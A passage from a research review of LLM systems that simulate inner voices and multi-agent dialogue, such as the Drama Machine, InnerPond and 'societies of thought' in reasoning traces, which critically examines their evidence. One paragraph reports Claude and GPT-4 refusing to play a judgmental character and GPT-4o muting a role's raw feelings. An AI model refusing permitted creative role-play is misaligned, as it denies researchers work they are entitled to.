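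The other play is a detective story of twelve turns, with a Director that changes the scene every four. Sasha is now a detective, and the Ego is Timothy, a cynical 24-year-old bartender who dropped out of college. Without a Superego, he trades sarcastic remarks with Sasha, makes long speeches and never changes. In the version with a Superego, Ben speaks for the parents, teachers, bosses and police officers of Timothy's past. Sasha questions Timothy about a knife he has found in an alley. In his first draft, he indignantly accuses her of pinning it on him. Ben advises him to be less indignant and address the substance, and Timothy then tells Sasha that he respects what she is doing but knows nothing about the knife. She starts to treat him less as a suspect and more as an assistant. When a customer pulls a gun in the bar, Timothy agrees to help people to safety, but repeatedly stops to ask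 Sasha for more openness. Magee and colleagues admit that the scene is unintentionally funny.

### Character growth or role drift

The harness stores the drafts, so a reader can trace how Timothy's indignant draft became a polite reply after Ben's comment. This is the study's best evidence that the private exchange affects the public one. Magee and colleagues generated the Ego's text with high randomness, so a new draft might have differed anyway, but this one follows Ben's advice closely.

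The effect on a whole story is harder to judge because the Director invented different plots for the two detective stories. Timothy faces questioning at a police station in the story without Ben, and a gunman in the story with him. The results also varied. In another run, the Superego made Timothy more suspicious of Sasha. A Superego that was too dominant turned the Ego into little more than a mouthpiece, and one that made only small suggestions left it unchanged. Magee and colleagues don't say how often any of this happened.

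The changes in the characters may also be simple departures from their role prompts. Jenny's prompt describes her as keen to share her experiences and not easily taken in by uplifting stories. She loses her scepticism when Cleo is absent and stops sharing when Cleo is present. Timothy's prompt includes instructions to resist advice, use emojis and not introspect. With Ben, he takes advice, drops the emojis and introspects at length. Magee and colleagues see a more layered character, though they note that he has lost his slangy way of speaking. The same changes also fit the definition of role drift. A reader can argue that a particular change makes sense for Timothy, but showing that the Superego produces changes of that kind, rather than just moving him away from his prompt, would take many runs with the same plot.

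Magee and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to play a theatre critic and score the four scripts out of ten. The scripts did not include the private exchanges between Ego and Superego.

| Script | Behavioural change | Introspection | Narrative divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenny without Superego | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Jenny with Superego | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Timothy without Superego | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Timothy with Superego | 7 | 8 | 6 |

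The scripts with a Superego score higher throughout, but the scores are suspiciously tidy. Jenny and Timothy get identical marks for behavioural change and introspection, although her story ends in a complete break with Sasha and his ends in grudging cooperation. Narrative divergence measures how far a story departs from how it would go without a Superego, so it is unclear what a score of 4 means for a story that never had one. Timothy also gets a high mark for introspection, which his role prompt forbids.

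Stranger still, the critic praised Jenny in the second script, apparently the one with Cleo, for being more willing to explore her past and for working it into her creative life. That sounds much more like the enthusiastic author than the woman who would not discuss lemon bars.

Magee and colleagues call their study exploratory and say they don't know whether a more elaborate role prompt could have made a single agent change as much. They also suspect that the Superego role leads a model into a familiar style of writing about inner voices. For example, one Superego came close to caricaturing Freud's idea when it scolded its Ego with "Oh Timothy, Timothy, Timothy!"

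Later systems suggest what a fair comparison could look like. *Geist in the Machine* (2026) uses an Ego and a Superego to write a tutor's replies, but some of its simulated students write their private thoughts and public answer in a single call. *PsychoAgent* (2026) uses one deciding model, whose prompt sets out the character's competing pressures, and treats the names id, ego and superego as optional interpretations. If a single call can portray inner conflict as well as two agents can, most of the Drama Machine's multi-agent setup is unnecessary. The exception is the step that rewrites what the User says, because it keeps Jenny from ever seeing Sasha's kind question, which a single model would have to read in order to distort.

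### From one script to three agents

*Humanoid Artificial Consciousness Designed with Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a single call to a GPT model to write a whole conversation between three layers of a mind. The layers come from an earlier theory of Freud's, which sorts mental life by how easily a person can become aware of it. *Self-awareness* reasons about the situation, *preconsciousness* worries about social norms and what people will think, and *unconsciousness* voices impulses and repressed feelings. The researchers later moved from a single call to several.

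Kim and colleagues created 16 characters, one for each type in the Myers-Briggs personality scheme, which is popular but scientifically disputed. They put each character through the same ten situations, from a lost wallet to a family's argument over ending a grandfather's life support. In a survey, 162 people rated how likely the characters' reactions were, and most characters averaged around 4 out of 5. The clear exception was a ten-year-old boy, who scored 1.7 points below the best-rated character, a retired social worker. Kim and colleagues had created the characters and the situations separately, and some of the situations had the boy driving or going to work.

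Two experts who read the inner conversations were less satisfied. They expected the unconscious to react quickly and emotionally, perhaps in a fragment of a sentence, but it spoke in long, well-argued paragraphs. Characters with opposite personalities also reasoned similarly. So a character's final reaction can seem natural even when the inner dialogue behind it does not. Kim and colleagues attributed the sameness mainly to having one model write every voice, and recommended using separate agents.

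Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Layered Consciousness with Multi-Agent Large Language Models*, followed this advice. Their Psychodynamic Model has an agent for each layer, and an *orchestrator*, a further set of prompts that runs the conversation:

1. The orchestrator reads the dialogue so far and picks the next speaker, aiming for a balance among the three.
2. That agent adds one to three sentences in the first person. Its role prompt includes an instruction not to pick up the other speakers' tone.
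3. The orchestrator decides whether the layers have discussed the matter enough, and answers only "True" or "False". The criteria include a consensus, a minimum number of turns (three, for example) and a last word from self-awareness.
4. After "False", the loop returns to step 1. After "True", the orchestrator writes the *final action*, which consists of an emotion and something the character says or does.

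Because each agent reads what the others have said, one agent can change the course of the discussion. The agents influence each other less in a related design, described in *On the Role of Contextual Information and Ego States* (2025). Its three agents represent the Parent, Adult and Child, which are parts of everyone's mind according to a school of psychotherapy called transactional analysis. Each agent drafts its own complete reply to the same conversation.

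The consensus check can pass while one agent still has doubts. Its prompt includes a worked example about repeated conflicts with a colleague, in which Self-awareness decides to have the personnel department arrange a mediation session. Unconsciousness goes along with this but doubts that it will change anything, and the correct output is still "True". People often make decisions while part of them remains unconvinced. The end of the discussion therefore shows only that the orchestrator found no need to continue, not that the agents resolved their conflict.

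The agents also receive a description of the person whose mind they are playing. Its *fixed state* contains lasting facts, such as age, education and first language, along with memories that shaped the person's character. Its *flexible state* contains recent events, current mood, and needs drawn from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, which runs from food and sleep up to self-fulfilment. Kim and colleagues tried describing needs and moods with numbers, short labels and ordinary sentences, and found that sentences worked best. In one description, a man facing grant deadlines and heavy teaching becomes overwhelmed by the need for sleep and intensely hungry for dinner.

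### One prank, three voices

In the paper's main example, the character is about to leave for work when a family member locks the car keys in the car as an April Fools' joke. Self-awareness speaks first, treating the prank as a harmless joke with bad timing. It wants to solve the problem with patience and humour while making the prank's effect clear. Preconsciousness adds that a measured response will protect the character's image as a calm leader, at home and elsewhere. Unconsciousness then objects, "You're boiling inside." Self-awareness admits the anger, but wants to channel it into solving the problem and talking to the family about respect and timing. In the final action, marked "calm yet firm", the character expresses appreciation for the joke, asks everyone to be more thoughtful next time, and starts arranging to get the keys out.

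The anger had no obvious effect on the reply. The self-awareness agent had already chosen patience and humour and planned to mention the effect of the prank, though the unconsciousness agent may have made the reply a little firmer. The prompts make a calm ending likely, since self-awareness has to restore harmony and speak last, and the final action should be decisive, reflective, strategic and empathetic. To find out whether unconsciousness matters, a researcher could generate the final action many times with and without its turn and compare the results. Kim and colleagues do not report such a test. A single example can't replace one, especially since their diagram of the system shows almost the same situation, a son locking the car, ending in a frustrated "I can't believe this!"

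At first, all three layers used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the unconsciousness layer was the weak one because the model's safety training muted the raw and socially unacceptable feelings that the role called for. Magee and colleagues had met similar resistance when Claude and GPT-4 refused to play a judgmental Superego for an earlier, adolescent version of Timothy. Kim and colleagues *fine-tuned* (trained further) a smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on conversations about emotional experiences. In the car keys example, GPT-4o's unconsciousness had produced a short speech on respect and the value of people's time. The fine-tuned model began with "This is stupid!" and pointed out that it was a workday, which is closer to the gut reaction that the experts had wanted in the earlier study.

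### What a 71% preference measures

Kim and colleagues then tested whether the fine-tuned agent improved the whole system. They gave the fine-tuned version and a baseline the same situations, and had GPT-4o judge which inner dialogue and final action were better on ten questions. Three questions covered how well the dialogue fitted the theory and the situation, three covered how natural and personal it was, and four covered how clearly it led to a sensible decision. Each question received 50 judgments, based on two character profiles, five outputs per profile and five judgments per output.

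A further test added needs to the character's short-term memory. The character's main concern was either physical needs or self-fulfilment, and each of the two was either satisfied or not. The test had eight conditions (2 × 2 × 2) and 400 judgments per question.

| | Without added needs | With the eight conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments per question | 50 | 400 |
| Judge preferred the fine-tuned version | 71.4% | 71.2% |
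| The three questions on naturalness and personality | 68.7% | 70.9% |
| The single question on expressing emotion | 62.0% | 69.8% |
| Standard deviation | 3.7 points | 2.3 points |

The judge seems to have had a real preference. The 400 judgments per question come from 80 pairs of outputs. Even if each pair counts only once, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about five points, so 71% is about four standard errors above an even split. But the outputs concern only two people, so the preference may not extend to other characters.

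It is less clear what the judge preferred. One passage describes the baseline only as the base model without additional training, but the paper's overview diagram labels it GPT-4o. If the diagram is right, the test compared a fine-tuned Llama with an ordinary GPT-4o, and the two models differ in size and original training as well as in the additional training on emotional conversations. A version using Llama as Meta released it would have shown how much the fine-tuning contributed.

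GPT-4o also judged a comparison that included its own output. Judge models often favour text like their own, which would have helped the baseline, so this bias can't explain why the baseline lost. A more serious problem is that only a model did the judging. Kim and colleagues argued that people without specialist knowledge could not assess such dialogues reliably, but in the earlier study they had used two experts. Those experts noticed that different characters sounded alike. ChatGPT also rated the dialogues, mostly favourably, but it could not detect this similarity because it assessed each case separately. A judge that compares two versions of one character's thoughts can't detect it either.

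The test also can't show whether three agents are better than one, since both versions had three. Kim and colleagues could have compared the three agents with the single-model script from their earlier study, but they report no such test.

The eight conditions also don't show that needs changed the character's behaviour. Showing that would require comparing how the same system acts when the character is hungry and when the character has eaten. Kim and colleagues instead compared two different systems in each condition and averaged the results. The judge could have preferred the fine-tuned system 71% of the time even if both systems had ignored the sentences about hunger. Kim and colleagues had predicted that the fine-tuned system would do equally well whatever the needs were, and their comparison is a reasonable test of whether it copes with varied input.

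They present the fall in standard deviation from 3.7 to 2.3 points as a sign of greater stability. But an average of 400 judgments varies less than an average of 50, whichever system produced the outputs. If every judgment independently had a 71% chance of favouring the fine-tuned version, the scores for the ten questions would have a standard deviation of about

√(0.71 × 0.29 / 50) = 6.4 points with 50 judgments, and

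√(0.71 × 0.29 / 400) = 2.3 points with 400.

The judgments weren't really independent, because the judge saw the same outputs repeatedly and answered all ten questions about them. This may be why the figure for 50 judgments is lower than 6.4. Even so, the larger number of judgments could explain the entire fall. The rise from 62.0% to 69.8% on expressing emotion is just as uncertain, since it is only about one standard error.

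### Voices for a real person

InnerPond's agents speak for a person who is present and can object. Jeon and colleagues chose to represent the person's inner voices as lotus leaves, which float apart on a pond but share roots under the water. They had first considered a group chat in which the voices would argue, but this implied that one of them had to win. They then considered stones, which clients in one form of therapy choose to represent parts of themselves, arrange on a surface and speak for in turn, but the stones looked too separate.

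A user of InnerPond goes through four stages, and can return to any of them:

1. **Making the voices.** The user has already answered questions about personality, work values, strengths, weaknesses and two possible careers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turns the answers into about ten leaves, each with a name such as "Myself, Seeking Stability", a viewpoint and a story in the first person. The user can edit, remove or add leaves, and talk to each one alone.
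2. **Arranging them.** The leaves start out grey and equal in size, so that none looks more important. The user changes their size, colour and position to show how they relate.
3. **Letting them talk.** The user picks two leaves. The model works out whether they conflict, complement each other or have little to do with each other, and suggests three topics. The user can join in or just watch.
4. **Saving the pond.** The user keeps a dated picture of the arrangement.

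A control prompt determines who speaks next and keeps one voice from dominating. When the user only watches, the harness adds an instruction to stop repeating viewpoints and engage more deeply with the other side. The design does not require the voices to agree.

Seventeen people aged 21 to 37, all undecided between two careers, tried InnerPond in sessions of about two hours. Nine kept every leaf the model had written for them, and the others removed one or two. Twelve added leaves of their own. One man created "Myself, Believing in Myself" to balance a leaf that expressed anxiety about being ordinary. On average, participants ended up with 11 leaves and talked individually to about five.

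Many participants recognised themselves in the leaves. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because people readily accept vague descriptions of their personality, and the model worked from their own answers. But one woman complained that a leaf about the prestige of being a professor made her seem to thirst for recognition, and another rejected a leaf about anxiety over success, saying "This is not me." The leaves seemed most authentic when they contained specific experiences, which also suggests that people were responding to more than flattering generalities.

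Some of the participants' reports are harder to interpret. One man at first denied what "Myself, Lacking Expertise" told him, but later thought he might have an anxiety he had never had time to notice. The agent may have helped him notice a real feeling, or it may have persuaded him that he had one. Another man tested "Myself, Craving Quick Success" by asking whether he should simply lower his expectations. The agent replied that he would regret it, and he found he couldn't refute this. But the agents had instructions to keep their core identity when challenged, so the agent's persistence isn't evidence that it was right about him.

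Participants' accounts of seeing their thoughts laid out are easier to take at face value. Several people paired leaves they expected to clash, such as one that wanted creative freedom and one that wanted money. One man said he could see both opinions more evenly than in his own head, where one side usually took over. A woman paired two leaves she thought were nearly the same, one wanting a stable life and one sensitive to other people's opinions, and realised that together they had been shaping her recent thinking about her career. Another participant thought of entering policy contests so she would not have to pursue her values only through a job. In all these cases, the participants did the reflecting themselves and needed the agents only to write believable voices.

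The voices could also be tiring. One participant felt drained after talking to a very negative leaf, even though it was part of her. Another said that "Myself, Hesitant to Decide" kept returning to its anxiety and seemed unlikely to offer a solution. This resembles degeneration of thought, but the agent repeated itself partly because its role was to hesitate. The format suited some people better than others. One man who rarely thought about himself could answer questions but struggled to think of any to ask, and another had expected the system to give more guidance.

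Jeon and colleagues wanted to explore how people experience such a system, not to measure whether it works. They report that some participants began to think about their careers less in terms of outside pressure and more in terms of what suited them. But parts of the study other than InnerPond also encouraged reflection. Participants sat in a dimly lit room with meditative music, and after each activity a researcher asked them why they had kept, deleted or moved particular leaves. Journaling with the same questions might have led to some of the same insights, but the study had no journaling group for comparison.

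## Several perspectives within one model's reasoning

In the systems described so far, a designer chooses the voices and writes prompts to produce them. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) report in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that some models produce several voices without such prompts. These are *reasoning models*, which developers train to write a long reasoning trace before the final answer. Kim and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the Psychodynamic Model) argue that the trace often resembles a conversation among people with different characters and skills, and that this conversation helps the model reach the right answer. They call it a "society of thought", which echoes Minsky's title. If they are right, a designer who adds separate critics to a reasoning model may be duplicating something the model already does.

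### Four signs of conversation

One example is a chemistry question about the number of distinct hydrogen atoms in a molecule. The trace from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, contains objections to its earlier lines, such as "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." The response from DeepSeek-V3, a conventional chat model built on the same base, contains no objections and gives the wrong answer, 8, as "a reasonable estimate".

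To find out how common this difference is, Kim and colleagues gave two reasoning models and four conventional ones 8,262 problems, ranging from logic puzzles to graduate-level science. All six had to write out their reasoning. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four conversational behaviours in each trace. For each reasoning model and its conventional relative, the table shows the difference, in percentage points, in the share of traces where a behaviour occurred more than once.

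| Behaviour | Typical wording or content | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | "Why...? Because..." | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Perspective shift | A move to a different idea or approach | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | "Wait, that can't be right..." | Not given | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | "Combining these insights..." | +19.1 | +34.4 |

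The comparison always uses traces for the same problem and adjusts for their length, because a longer trace has more room for every behaviour. The adjustment is less reliable when the two models' traces overlap little in length. If hardly any of V3's traces are as long as R1's, the adjustment depends on a guess about what a V3 trace of that length would contain.

Kim and colleagues do not list conflict among the behaviours that were significantly more common in DeepSeek-R1 than in V3. This fits poorly with a theory of internal debate, although the judge found more disagreement, tension and other negative reactions in R1's traces. The judge's counts agreed reasonably well with a human rater's, with scores from 0.63 for question and answer to 0.86 for conflict, where 1 is perfect agreement.

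Conversational behaviours were also more common when DeepSeek-R1 worked on harder problems, and rare on simple ones such as evaluating a string of "and", "or" and "not". This could mean that conversation helps with hard problems, or just that the model changes its approach whenever one fails, and approaches fail more often on hard problems.

A further analysis divided the reasoning models' accuracy advantage among several possible routes. Conversational behaviours and social roles, such as asking, agreeing and disagreeing, accounted for a little over 20% of it, partly because traces with more of them also contained more checking and backtracking. The abstract presents these behaviours as together accounting for the accuracy advantage, but by the paper's own estimate most of it came by other routes.

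### Counting the voices

Kim and colleagues also had the judge model estimate how many perspectives each trace contained. The judge then filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire on behalf of each perspective, described its expertise, and assigned every part of the trace to one of the perspectives. In one task, the models had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." The judge found seven perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's trace and only one in DeepSeek-V3's. One of the seven produced ideas, and another compared them with the original sentence and objected to the added word "deep-seated".

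Nobody knows the true number of perspectives in a trace, so Kim and colleagues tested the judge on 1,196 human debates with two to eight participants. They removed the speakers' names and joined the speeches into one block of text. The judge's estimates of the number of speakers followed the true numbers closely (a rank correlation of 0.86). It attributed 82% of the words to the right person in debates with two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. The scoring matched the judge's labels to the real speakers in whichever way gave the best result. With two speakers, this guarantees a score of at least 50% even if the labels are assigned at random, and the judge's 82% is well above that minimum.

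This shows that the judge can separate speakers when there are several. But a single model writes each reasoning trace, and the test included no text by a single author. The test can't show how often the judge would find several people in one mathematician's notes on a problem that took many attempts. The instructions may also encourage the judge to find several people, because they ask it to describe the personality of each perspective. The judge often found fewer voices in the conventional models' traces, but those traces also contain fewer changes of mind.

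The personality scores are the weakest part of this evidence. Kim and colleagues compared the judge's descriptions of expertise with the debaters' biographies and found a moderate correlation of 0.55 between estimated and actual diversity, but they report no similar check for personality. In the chemistry trace, the perspective that questioned earlier steps got the lowest possible score for agreeableness, and the one that struggled to picture the molecule got the highest possible score for neuroticism. These scores may only reflect that one passage contains checking and another contains uncertainty. Perspectives varied more in agreeableness and neuroticism, and less in conscientiousness, in reasoning models' traces than in conventional models' traces. Any text that alternates between careful doubt and careful planning might produce that pattern, even without distinct characters.

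Kim and colleagues take no position on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one computational mind's simulation of such a discussion, and they suggest that the distinction may be unclear even for human thought. Their evidence is about the voicing of perspectives rather than introspection.

### Turning up surprise

A correlation between conversation and accuracy doesn't show that one causes the other. Kim and colleagues therefore tried to change the amount of conversation in a model's traces while it solved *Countdown* problems. In this game, a player combines a few given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, using each number at most once. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can reach 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game has no standard solution method, so it helps to try many combinations and notice when one fails.

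The researchers steered the model by adding a direction to its activations. They found this direction with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Its 32,768 features came from a middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The team chose feature 30939, which is active on words like "Oh!". A judge model summarised it as a marker of surprise, realisation or acknowledgement, and about 66% of the sampled passages that activated it were conversational.

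At every step of writing, the program replaced the layer's activations *h* with

*h′* = *h* + *s* × *d*,

where *d* is the direction of the surprise feature and *s* is the strength of the steering. On 1,024 Countdown problems, the model was right 27.1% of the time without steering, 54.8% with *s* = +10 and 23.8% with *s* = −10. All four conversational behaviours became more common with positive steering and less common with negative steering. Pushing harder, to 15 in either direction, lowered accuracy.

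Something about this feature matters for Countdown, but it is less certain that the conversation does. Steering could make the model search longer, which could then produce both the right answer and the conversational text. The sample traces suggest this. For a problem with the numbers 46, 54, 52 and 77 and the target 75, the unsteered model wrote a single paragraph and proposed an equation that used numbers it was not given, such as 2.5. The steered model reached (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) = 75 after trying so many combinations that Kim and colleagues cut the middle of the trace when they printed it. Kim and colleagues adjusted their counts of conversational behaviours for length, but they do not describe doing the same for accuracy. A fairer test would allow both versions the same number of words, or have the unsteered model continue until it had tried as many combinations as the steered one.

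Their analysis of how steering affects accuracy doesn't settle the matter. About 22% of the effect went through checking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. They call the rest a direct effect, but "direct" here only means that it did not pass through anything they measured, so it could include the effect of a longer search.

Kim and colleagues compared the surprise feature with others. They steered 300 randomly chosen conversational features and 300 non-conversational ones, each on 16 problems. Accuracy was 4.2 points higher on average with the conversational features, and much higher still with the surprise feature. This shows that not every disturbance of the activations works equally well. But the conversational features also had to be active near the start of a sentence, and the others did not. Steering at the start of a sentence may be a good way to make a model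 begin a new attempt, whether or not the feature has anything to do with conversation.

A feature may also detect something narrower than its label suggests. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns that a feature that seems to detect reasoning may only respond to a cue word such as "wait", which is common in reasoning traces. The feature labelled "surprise" could likewise respond only to cue words. Steering it changed more than single words, but the label doesn't explain how.

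A similar problem affects the finding that steering activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise. The labels were applied so broadly that almost half of all features counted as related to expertise. One of the personality features that became more active was "informal expressions of confusion or frustration". That label describes the style of the steered traces, which often use "Hmm" and "Wait", so the feature's activity is not independent evidence of a personality behind them.

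### Learning from dialogues and monologues

The training experiments avoid some of these difficulties because they change what a model has learned, not its activations during a task. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and a program adjusts its weights to make the successful kinds of output more likely. The model was Qwen2.5 3B, a small base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Its reward for each attempt was

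*R* = 0.9 × (correct answer) + 0.1 × (correct format),

where each term was 1 or 0. Conversation earned nothing.

Over 250 training steps, accuracy on Countdown rose from almost zero to about 58%. Questions, answers and conflicts of perspective became more common. At step 40, the model was listing combinations mechanically. By step 120, it was writing "Again no luck" and "Maybe we can try using negative numbers". The judge model identified two characters, a methodical problem-solver and a more exploratory one, and Kim and colleagues interpret "we" as the two recognising that they are a group. People who work alone also write "we" in mathematics, so the word is weak evidence for this interpretation.

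Two other trends fit the idea of a society less well. Perspective shifts declined after about step 160, as the model began to find answers with fewer of them, and reconciliation hardly increased. The model had learned to replace one approach with another more than to combine them, which is sensible in Countdown but not much like how a group reaches agreement.

In the most informative experiment, Kim and colleagues gave the model examples to imitate before reinforcement learning began. One version learned from dialogues in which two, three or four characters solved Countdown problems together. Another learned from monologues that reached the same correct answers to the same 600 problems. A larger Qwen model wrote both sets of examples. The researchers repeated the experiment with a small Llama model.

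| Model and training step | After dialogues | After monologues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

Both models learned faster at first with dialogues than with monologues, but the two Qwen versions reached almost the same final accuracy. The main text claims that dialogue generally led to higher final accuracy, but only the Llama results support this, and the caption of the relevant figure describes the two formats as eventually converging. The abstract of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* published by the International Conference on Machine Learning claims faster improvement than in the base models and omits the January version's comparison with monologues.

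The paper's printed examples suggest another explanation for the head start. In the dialogue, one character computes 5 × 4 = 20 and notes that the target is 32, and the other replies, "Wait, let me recalculate." The monologue computes 30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8 and 8 × 4 = 32 without a failed attempt, then checks the result. If the other examples are similar, the dialogues taught the model to recover from failed attempts, while the monologues mostly showed it successful ones. Kim and colleagues argue that any difference must come from the format because the problems and answers were the same. A third set of examples, in which a single voice made and corrected the same mistakes, would test that claim.

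Learning from Countdown dialogues also helped a model when it was later trained to tell true political headlines from false ones. This suggests that the model learned something more general than arithmetic. But the comparison model had been given no examples, so monologues might have helped just as much.

### Reasoning without "wait"

Later studies have not repeated these experiments, but several have examined words such as "wait" and "hmm", which make many traces sound conversational. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the origin of "wait" by examining 18 reinforcement-learning runs that began with base models that hardly ever used it. Accuracy on competition-style mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs "wait" remained rarer than one in 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and similar openings such as "hold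 on" did not replace it.

One 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, although the prompt format made its starting score unusually low. The model used the word "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens. A model can therefore learn to solve many more problems without learning to interrupt itself with "wait".

Models usually picked up the word "wait" from training text. Of 14 models that did not use it before learning from other models' reasoning traces, 13 used it afterwards. The Llama model that Kim and colleagues steered had also learned from such traces, and it writes "wait" almost five times per thousand tokens. Its conversational style may be largely an imitation of DeepSeek-R1's.

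This evidence qualifies but doesn't refute the claim that conversation emerges from reinforcement learning. "Again no luck" and "Maybe we can try using negative numbers" contain none of the usual markers, but a judge could still count them as signs of a changed approach. Kou and colleagues also found that some training recipes greatly increase "wait" in models that already use it. In one such model, OLMo-3, they inserted arithmetic errors into half-finished solutions to see whether a word like "wait" or "actually" would follow. After reinforcement learning, these words distinguished wrong steps from right ones better than before, but the model also wrote them more often when nothing was wrong. The words can therefore give some information about errors even when the model has copied the habit of using them.

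Kou and colleagues' data give a reason for caution about judge models, because one judge model's labels for revision showed the opposite trend to human labels. Kim and colleagues compared their judge with a human rater, but most of their results depend on trends and differences that only judge models measured.

If conversational words did important work, removing them should lower accuracy. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, blocked a list of them, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "we", in two Qwen models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. These are the percentages of correct answers on a first attempt:

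| Benchmark | 1.5B model, normal | 1.5B model, words blocked | 7B model, normal | 7B model, words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 28.0 | 28.5 | 63.7 | 66.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 7.7 | 8.9 | 38.7 | 41.5 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.1 | 10.1 | 21.6 | 23.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.6 | 75.6 | 91.2 | 89.5 |

Blocking the words helped a little on the general benchmarks and had mixed effects in mathematics. Differences on AIME are especially uncertain because it has only 30 problems. Some of the gains may have come from the limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, since a model that uses fewer tokens reconsidering its work is more likely to finish within it. But the words were clearly not essential, and Yu and colleagues found that the models could still check and revise their work without them. The experiment therefore shows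 that checking doesn't need a conversational tone, but not that checking is useless.

The words don't reliably show that a model is still deciding on an answer, either. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found them about equally common before and after a model settled on its answer.

### Private reasoning as internalised conversation

In February 2026, Musat, Tolins and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Position* that developers should train models on conversation because it can become private thought. Their argument starts from Vygotsky's view that thinking develops out of conversation with other people. They do not cite Kim and colleagues, but their proposal could explain why a reasoning trace would resemble a discussion.

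They defend three positions. The first is that good reasoning is an internalised form of social interaction, especially of the friction when partners misunderstand each other or disagree. The second is that a model should learn from its own account of an event as well as from the raw data, by discussing the event from several points of view and then training on that discussion. The third is that the quality of the dialogues a model learns from limits how well it can reason alone. If its training partners always agree with it, its inner critic will be too agreeable as well.

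This last argument may explain why giving a model the role of critic so often disappoints. A role prompt can include an instruction to criticise, but it can't supply the skill. Musat and colleagues suggest training models with a "Socratic Obstacle", a partner designed to introduce ambiguity and demand justification. They would reward the partners for repairing misunderstandings and achieving a shared goal, not just for agreeing. As evidence that disagreement is useful, they cite Collaborative Reasoner, an earlier project in which training on conversations that resolved disagreements improved results by up to 29% over solitary reasoning.

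Musat and colleagues use "introspection" for the whole process of proposing, questioning and combining ideas in an inner dialogue. This process is much closer to revision and voicing perspectives than to introspection in the strict sense.

They also describe a strong rival explanation, that inner dialogue helps only because it gives the model more computation before it answers. Some models can reason without writing words, by feeding their internal activations back in as input. If extra computation is what matters, conversation may be an inefficient way to use it. Extra computation could also account for the doubled accuracy in the steering experiment.

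To test their first position, Musat and colleagues propose training some models on solitary reasoning and others on reasoning derived from disputes between agents, then comparing them on unfamiliar tasks. They would give up the hypothesis if the solitary models did equally well. The experiment with dialogues and monologues comes close to this, and its early results favour dialogue. But one model wrote the dialogues, so they were not records of real disputes between agents, and the only test on an unfamiliar task did not include the models trained on monologues.

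The experiments provide even less evidence on the other two positions. Kim and colleagues did not have models learn from their own interpretations of events or compare good dialogues with poor ones. Their Qwen results count somewhat against the idea that dialogue sets an upper limit, since the version trained on monologues nearly caught up with the one trained on dialogues. The Llama version did not, so the limit may depend on the model.

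These experiments also cannot show that social interaction has to come first. The base model that developed conversational behaviour through reinforcement learning had no conversation partner, but it had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, much of it arguments, interviews and other exchanges between people. Musat and colleagues could reasonably count this earlier training as the social stage, but every large language model has been through it, so there is no model without it to use as a comparison.

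## How a behavioural shift is measured

A behavioural shift is a difference in behaviour between two conditions, so a study's conclusions depend heavily on which conditions it compares. Several of the experiments described above lack the comparison that would have settled their main question, such as a run with four identical critics or one without the unconscious voice. Researchers use four main designs.

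| Design | What it isolates | What it confounds |
|---|---|---|
| Private answers before and after a dialogue | The total change in an agent's answer | The partner's influence, the effect of asking twice, and the effect of the agent's own messages |
| Pausing the dialogue to question one agent | When the answer changes | Everything that happened since the last pause, and the wording of the question |
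| Removing or exchanging one role | What that role contributes | The role's instructions, the facts it supplies and the length of its messages |
| Varying several conditions in every combination | Whether one condition changes the effect of another | Whatever else changes along with a condition |

### Private answers before and after

In the simplest design, a researcher asks an agent for a private answer, lets the dialogue run and asks again. Baltaji and colleagues did this in 2024.

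In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used the design to test whether agents could stand in for a public that debates policy. Six simulated Korean citizens, three on each side of a question, each spoke once per round for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides.

Two controls suggest that persuasion is not the main cause of this shift. In the first, Jang and colleagues repeated the private question without any discussion, and 16% of the answers changed (5% to 30% across six models). In the second, a *sealed monologue*, each agent wrote its usual turns but saw only its own. For five of the six models, the groups ended with almost the same balance of opinion as after a debate, although different agents may have changed their answers. The researchers did find a small effect of the other speakers. Without the controls, however,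 they could have attributed to the debate changes that also happen when an agent sees only its own turns.

### Pausing the dialogue: Ask WhAI

Comparing a model's answers before and after a dialogue doesn't show when they changed. Moore, Kim and colleagues at Stanford University built a tool that pauses a simulation at chosen points so that someone can inspect it, much as a debugger pauses a program (*Ask WhAI*, 2025).

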